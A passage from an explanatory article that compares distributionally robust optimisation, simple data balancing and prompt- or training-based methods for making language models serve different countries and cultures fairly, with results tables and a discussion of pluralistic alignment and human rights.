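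Group labels help, because a few wrong labels have little effect on the average loss of a large group. A group would still get too much weight if most of its text were noisy, or if its loss were not comparable with the other groups' losses. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending DORO to group DRO but leave this to future work.

Later research has produced stronger guarantees for much simpler models. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's algorithm has no proven limit on its error. They prove a limit proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ for their own algorithm, but only for models that apply a simple function to a weighted sum of the inputs. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove a guarantee for group DRO with arbitrarily wrong labels, but only for a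 single artificial neuron. They also report promising results from using part of the algorithm in language-model pretraining, which the guarantee does not cover.

Sampling in fixed proportions is less vulnerable to data errors than DRO. It repeats whatever errors a small corpus contains, as with the mislabelled Marathi text, but it doesn't sample a group more because that group has more errors. Adaptive sampling does, because, like DRO, it gives more weight to groups with higher losses. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes reweighting as a way to reduce the influence of noisy or poisoned examples, but that requires lowering the weight of suspicious examples, and DRO would usually raise it.

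### Simple balancing as a rival

Even when DRO works, it may not be worth the trouble. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two simpler methods. One draws all groups equally often. The other discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. These are the worst-group accuracies:

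| Method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding data | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's higher average comes entirely from the sentence-pair task. On the other three tasks it averaged 81.3%, the same as equal sampling and slightly less than discarding data. Discarding data was also about seven times as fast as group DRO, because it left so few examples. On the hair-colour task, it kept only about 5,500 of more than 162,000 photographs.

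Ordinary training did far better in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues', probably in part because Idrissi and colleagues chose each method's settings and stopping point by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for equal sampling, discarding data and group DRO. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Similarly, DORO trains without group labels, but Zhai and colleagues needed them to choose the best version and found no satisfactory way to do without them.

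Later work on classifiers has mostly supported balancing. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied a low-compute method that trains a model normally and then retrains only its final layer on unseen data. Earlier studies had reported gains for small groups even when the new data seemed no better balanced than the old. Hill and colleagues found no gain when the group proportions were actually the same, and large gains when the new data was better balanced. Two versions of the method that did not use group labels in retraining balanced the groups indirectly.

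*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives one theoretical reason for discarding data. The paper studies a classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When extreme examples are fairly common, a larger group tends to have more of them and can shift the boundary in its favour. Making the groups equal in size removes this advantage.

Discarding data makes much less sense in pretraining, where the model also needs the text for its knowledge. In mC4, cutting English to the size of Yoruba would discard nearly all of the English text. Equal sampling is more practical, and developers can improve on it. In the *XDoGE* experiment, the chosen language weights matched or improved on the perplexity of equal weights in every language. *XDoGE* learns the weights during training but then uses them as fixed proportions, much as DoReMi does. The result therefore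 supports careful sampling more than training the final model with DRO.

### Facts that no document contains

If a group has no documents in the training data, resampling has nothing to draw more often and DRO has no loss to give more weight. The definition of DRO that Zhai and colleagues use in their 2022 paper has this limit, since every distribution it considers must give zero probability to anything that has none in the training data. DRO therefore prepares a model only for the worst case among texts the developer already has.

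Missing facts can be hard to notice. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 documents about a country, but none gives its emergency number. Raising the country's share of training from 1% to 10% would make the model better at predicting those documents and lower the country's measured loss, but the model would still have to guess the number. Other documents from the same source may also omit the number, so a developer who measures loss on them would need a separate test, such as LocQA, to find the gap.

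Data from a related group can sometimes supply missing facts, since a fact absent from text in a country's own language may appear in English or French. But Mukherjee and colleagues found limits to this when they left out a continent's news.

Zhai and colleagues recommend collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model. Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data" when the aim is to help the worst group. These positions are compatible because more text from the majority can leave a small group worse off, while text from the missing group is the only source of some facts.

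### Groups that are too broad or too small

Both methods usually require the developer to name the groups first, and a country is often too broad a group. Suppose a model's loss is 1.0 for 90% of people in country A, 4.0 for the other 10%, and 1.5 for everyone in country B. Country A's average is 1.3, so group DRO gives more weight to B, although the worst-served people live in A. Equal sampling by country wouldn't help them either, because they would still supply only a tenth of A's examples.

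Balancing broad groups can even harm the minorities inside them. In the bird dataset, landbirds outnumbered waterbirds by 3.31 to 1. When LaBonte and colleagues discarded landbirds to make the two equal, they also removed most of the few photographs of landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. A developer who cut back English text to make room for other languages could lose much of the English text from Nigeria or India.

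Dividing countries by region, religion or age would expose these minorities but leave fewer examples of each. A model might serve 100 groups equally well, with an average loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 between examples. With 25 examples per group, each measured average would have a standard error of 0.2, and the worst-looking group would typically average about 1.5 by chance alone. With 2,500 examples per group, it would average about 1.05.

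This affects DRO and adaptive sampling more than fixed sampling, because they respond to the measured losses. The problem is worse during training because the measurements come from small batches. With 100 groups, a batch of 32 examples leaves at least 68 groups without a new measurement.

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) found this problem in newer language models. They trained four Llama models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and some were rare. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' scores by an average of 1.9 points on the main labels and 1.6 on the detailed ones.

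Their own method keeps a running average of each group's loss, so one unlucky batch has little effect. It raises the weight only of groups that remain difficult, limits how far the weight can rise, and never lowers the weight of easier groups. On average, its label scores were 1.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than with standard group DRO. The gains are small, and the groups were types of message rather than countries. But the gains fit the speech results, where group DRO also needed limits on its weights.

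Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, instead build the uncertainty into the objective. A group's training examples may be unrepresentative because there are few of them or because the group has changed since. The method therefore considers every distribution $P$ within a distance $\epsilon_g$ of the group's observed distribution $\hat{P}_g$:

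$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_g q_g\;\max_{P:\,W(P,\hat{P}_g)\le\epsilon_g}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. In practice, the algorithm alters each training example slightly to increase its loss, with a penalty for moving it too far. It then calculates the group losses from the altered examples and updates the group weights and the model as usual.

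Konti and colleagues tested this on financial data, using a network with two small hidden layers. Applying it to text would be harder, because a sentence can't change by a tiny amount the way a number can. The algorithm also uses the same penalty for every group, so it doesn't automatically make a larger allowance for groups with fewer examples, whose distributions are the least certain. Sagawa and colleagues' $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ adjustment does, and it is much simpler to calculate.

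Extra allowances for small groups protect those that may be worse served than they appear, but they also direct training towards groups that may have no problem. Czolgowski and Iyasele did the opposite, ranking groups by the lower end of a confidence interval. This avoids acting on chance results but can overlook a badly served group with few respondents. Only more data from the small groups would reduce both risks.

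## Should one model satisfy every group or adapt to each?

When groups disagree and the prompt doesn't show who is asking, a single answer can only be a compromise. In the 95/5 example, no probability for answer A suits both groups. A developer has to decide what a good answer to such a question is before choosing a remedy.

### Three aims

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model whose users disagree. Suppose someone asks whether unmarried couples should live together, and 70% of a population would say yes.

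- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable views, so every answer would explain both positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as that of people in Jordan. Cultural prompting is an attempt at this.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does. Over many conversations, 70% of the answers would be yes.

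These aims can conflict. The minority view would appear in every answer under Overton pluralism, but in only 30% of answers under distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to meet all three.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but a person who asks for advice sees only one answer, which would be chosen at random. It also requires a target population, and a chatbot with users everywhere has no obvious one. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor choice could give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Steerable pluralism can reduce a broad group to a stereotype.

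Matching a whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would match the overall figure of 50% but be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Targeted sampling can serve distributional pluralism. Suppose the minority in the 95/5 example wrote 5% of the text but makes up 40% of the population. If 40% of the training examples came from the minority's text, the model would give the minority's answer a probability of 0.4. Group DRO would give that answer a probability of 0.5 whatever the groups' sizes, so the model would match the population only if the two groups were equally large.

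Both methods can serve steerable pluralism if the training prompts name the group and the model has not yet learned that group's answers. Neither teaches a model to present several views in one answer. Developers would need examples or rewards that favour such answers, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a small model to give them. But Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work up to October 2026 and found no study meeting their criteria that tested whether a model presents the range of views within a particular country.

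Tuning may also undo what sampling achieves. Sorensen and colleagues compared several older base models with their tuned versions on GlobalOpinionQA, and the tuned versions' answers were always further from people's. For Gemma 7B, the average distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japanese answers and from 0.36 to 0.52 for American answers. Tuning had concentrated the model's answers on fewer options, so they matched neither country's spread of opinion. The change was therefore not simply a shift towards American views.

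### Should the worst-served group come first?

Group DRO follows the maximin principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The best-known argument for maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their characteristics or circumstances. He argued that people who might end up in any position would protect themselves against the worst one. By the same reasoning, someone who didn't know whether they would live in Ohio or Chad would want a language model to work acceptably in both.

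Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, used the same thought experiment to argue that people behind the veil should instead maximise their expected benefit. If they are equally likely to be anyone, that means maximising the average. Harsanyi also argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. The earlier translation example is arguably one, since group DRO considered only the highest loss and so selected losses of 1.0 on all three languages over losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1.

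There are compromises between the average and the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers both:

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the benefit to person $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much inequality matters. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula gives the average, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the lowest benefit. At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula is undefined, the geometric mean replaces it. Suppose one policy gives two people benefits of 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 4. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the policies tie, and at any higher value the equal one scores higher. The mathematics doesn't determine which value of $\alpha$ is right.

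Maximin also ranks two models the same if they serve the worst-off group equally badly, even if one is much better for everybody else. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that 83% of the entries in a 2021 search competition tied when judged only by their worst result. A rule called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst, and so on.

As *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out, applying maximin to groups can also overlook badly served people in a group that does well on average. But maximin depends less than equal sampling on how a developer draws the groups. If the developer splits one of two groups in half, equal sampling raises that group's share of training from a half to two-thirds. The worst-group loss stays the same if both halves have the same loss.

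All these arguments assume that the developer can measure how much people benefit, and a model's loss does not measure that. A low loss on survey questions means the model predicts people's answers well, which may not help an Egyptian who wants advice about a lease. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) makes social welfare the objective instead of accuracy. Developers would then have to measure welfare across countries, and people in different places may not use rating scales in the same way.

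Rawls's theory also includes a constraint that group DRO lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's first principle guarantees everyone equal basic rights and liberties, and its rule about inequalities applies only once these rights and liberties are secure. If most people in a group would deny some of its members those rights, group DRO would still train the model to agree with the majority.

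### Does reducing the Western default threaten human rights?

In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) looked for such a conflict in five models, all now old. They gave the models questions from the World Values Survey, ranked countries by how similar people's answers were to each model's, and correlated this ranking with measures of how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the countries are. To find conflicts with human rights, they had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM check every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters, and used the majority judgement. The table shows the correlation for "Western" and the share of answers that conflicted with at least one article.

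| Model | Correlation with being Western | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

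The paper concludes that the models less aligned with WEIRD values, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Those figures match the gaps between the two models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. The comparison is much less clear with GPT-3.5, which had the highest correlation with being Western but almost the same rate of conflict as Qwen, and the highest rate of all under the Southeast Asian charter. With only five models, GPT-4's good result could easily be due to its greater ability or its preference tuning rather than its Western values.

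Some of the judgements are also questionable. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" to a survey question about how often a country's elections exclude opposition candidates. The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, although the answer reports an abuse without endorsing it. The judges agreed with people on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, so the judges' mistakes could account for differences of 2 to 4 percentage points.

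On some questions, though, the conflict is real. Llama 3 and BLOOM both generated answers agreeing that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that faithfully reproduced Tajik opinion would usually give an answer other than "never justified".

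Concern for human rights is not a good reason to keep the Western default, because the opinions of Western majorities are not the same as human rights. African, Asian and Latin American states were among the supporters of the Universal Declaration in 1948, and the regional charters share its core principles. Even GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five models, agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility.

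Developers can instead treat human rights as a separate limit on what a model endorses, whichever culture it is answering for. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models to follow written principles (constitutional AI), but expect this to resolve the conflict only partly. Giving less weight to preferences far from a global model's, as in the reward-model study, would be a poor substitute because unusual preferences are not necessarily harmful. A model can also describe an opinion without endorsing it, so it should give the accurate figure to a researcher studying attitudes in Tajikistan but still tell a man who asks whether he may hit his wife that he may not.

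### Adapting through prompts and debate

If the country is known, the model can adapt to it instead of compromising. Naming the country in the prompt often helps. In March 2026, Eren and colleagues tested whether software could find a better prompt. One language model wrote candidate instructions, and the target model used each one to answer the cultural map's ten questions for many countries. The software kept the instruction that brought the answers closest to those of people in each country. The researchers searched using four-fifths of the countries and tested the result on the rest, repeating the process until every country had been tested once.

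The table shows the average distance on the map. The simple prompt was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. The last column shows the most successful of four versions of the search, in which GPT-OSS 120B wrote the instructions.

| Model | No country named | Simple prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
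| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt was better than the simple one for four of the five models. When a much smaller model wrote the instructions, only Llama 4 clearly benefited. Some prompts improved the average but made results worse for particular countries.

The test used countries that were new to the software but repeated the same ten questions. An instruction to give more traditional answers, for instance, could therefore raise the score for many countries without improving the model's understanding of any of them. The map's other weaknesses also apply. An optimised prompt is worth trying because it requires almost no extra resources once the software has found it, but developers should first test it on different questions.

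In January 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed a method that works without knowing the user's country. The same model answers as five characters, who live in Amsterdam, Guangzhou, Nairobi, Amman and Chennai. Each character then reads the others' answers and revises its own, looking for points of agreement while keeping some differences. A final step combines the five revised answers into one. This takes 11 calls to the model instead of one, so it is much slower and more expensive.

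On 100 everyday questions in English, the share of GPT-4o's answers rated free of cultural bias rose from 47.6% to 57.6%, averaged over eight judge models. The share rose from 69% to 86% when GPT-4o judged its own answers by playing a panel of culturally varied characters who voted.

The benefit seems to depend on the method's exact setup. In a separate test with one judge, the full method scored 80%, but versions with one and three rounds of answers scored 53% and 64%. Removing the characters or the search for common ground lowered the score to about 60%. These tests appear to have used Qwen3 8B, which scored 63% without debate. If so, nearly every variation did about as well as an ordinary answer or worse. The researchers did not repeat their runs, so they can't say how stable the results are.

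A high score may also be the wrong goal. The method rewards answers that favour no culture, and its instructions tell the characters to turn culture-specific details into general principles. An answer about dinner that mentions Jordanian mansaf and Kenyan ugali is more varied than one about roast chicken, but it still may not help someone in Mumbai. The method also uses a single character, a woman in Nairobi, to represent all of Africa. Wu and Bodhwani note that combining several perspectives can't recover a perspective that was never included.

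### Training preferences to depend on context

Making a model neutral in every context would remove correct associations. If a sentence mentions a traditional Korean drink, the model should favour sikhye, a sweet rice drink, over espresso. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that trains a model for contexts with and without cultural cues together. Each training example compares a local name with a Western one in two sentences, one with a cue, such as "A representative Korean dessert drink", and one without, such as "Alone at home, drinking".

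The method scores a name $e$ in a sentence $c$ as

$$s(e \mid c) = \ln P(e \mid c) - \alpha \ln P_0(e)$$

where $P_0(e)$ is the probability that the original model gave the name with no sentence before it. Subtracting this term adjusts for how common the name is. If $\Delta(c)$ is the local name's score minus the Western name's, training in effect minimises

$$-w_1\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(c_g)}{\tau}\right) + w_2\left(\frac{\Delta(c_n)}{\kappa}\right)^2 + w_3\left(\frac{\Delta(c_n)-\Delta_0(c_n)}{\lambda}\right)^2$$

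The first term rewards the model for preferring the local name in the sentence with a cue, $c_g$. The second reduces the gap between the two scores in the neutral sentence, $c_n$. The third limits how far that gap moves from its original value, $\Delta_0(c_n)$. The weights $w$ and the constants $\tau$, $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. As with Bielik's extra training, only a small set of added parameters changes.

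The researchers tested the method on the Arabic and Asian sentences from CAMeL and Camellia, using sentences and names kept out of training. The table shows how often the Western name scored higher, averaged over Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese, Hindi and Arabic. The targets are 0% with a cue and 50% without one.

| Model | With a cue, before and after | Without a cue, before and after |
|---|---|---|
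| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1%, 9.0% | 38.9%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.1%, 17.7% | 42.4%, 50.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3%, 31.7% | 44.7%, 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.6%, 10.1% | 46.0%, 53.2% |

Across all ten languages tested, the figure with a cue fell from 43% to 24%, and the figure without one was 50.2% after training. Llama's scores on five general tests fell by at most 0.38 percentage points.

Training needed both kinds of sentence because a model that isn't also trained to balance the scores of the two neutral sentences can do well on cued ones by favouring local names everywhere. When the researchers dropped the balancing term, Llama scored the Western name higher in only 37% of neutral comparisons. An older debiasing method, BiasEdit, had a similar side effect in Korean. It lowered this share for Llama from 47% to 21% with a cue, but also from 49% to 22% without one. That comparison favours CoCoA,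 however, because the researchers trained BiasEdit only on neutral sentences.

The adjustment for common names makes the results look closer to real use than they are. Suppose a sentence raises the probability of "sikhye" from one in a million to one in 10,000, and that of "espresso" from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Sikhye gets the higher adjusted score because its probability rose 100-fold and espresso's only tenfold, but the model is still ten times as likely to write "espresso". A low figure therefore shows that the model responds to the cue, but doesn't show that it will choose the local name.

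The 50% target is also debatable. Someone writing in Korean probably lives in Korea, so an ideal model would use the language as a clue. If the aim is distributional pluralism, the right figure depends on what people in Korea drink.

Lee and colleagues trained a separate version of each model for each language, so they did not show that one model can serve all ten languages at once. They compared local names only with Western ones, which leaves open whether a gain for Korean would make the model worse for Japanese. They also adjusted the weights by hand for seven of the 40 combinations of model and language, and they tested the models only on filling in names, not on writing stories or giving advice. Even so, CoCoA comes closer than the other methods in this section to what most users need, because it changes the model's preferences only where the context calls for it.

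### Who has to say where they are from?

Prompt optimisation requires a country's name, and CoCoA requires an explicit cue. As long as the default is Western, an American can usually get a suitable answer just by asking, while someone in Egypt has to name their country. They may not know they need to, since answers written for Americans aren't always labelled as such.

Naming a country can also make an answer worse. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a demographic label may trigger an exaggerated association, as seems to have happened when Anthropic's model answered for Russians. They recommend including test questions on which groups barely differ, because naming a group should hardly change those answers. One label may also not be enough, since an Egyptian living in London might want Egyptian advice about a wedding but needs the British emergency number.

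Apps could do some of this work by saving a country in the user's settings or using the device's location, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. That would settle most factual questions, where a single model can adapt to each user without giving others worse answers. But location doesn't reveal what a person values. If someone in Amman asks whether to move in with a partner, the model should not assume that they share the majority's view. It could explain the main positions or ask what matters to them.
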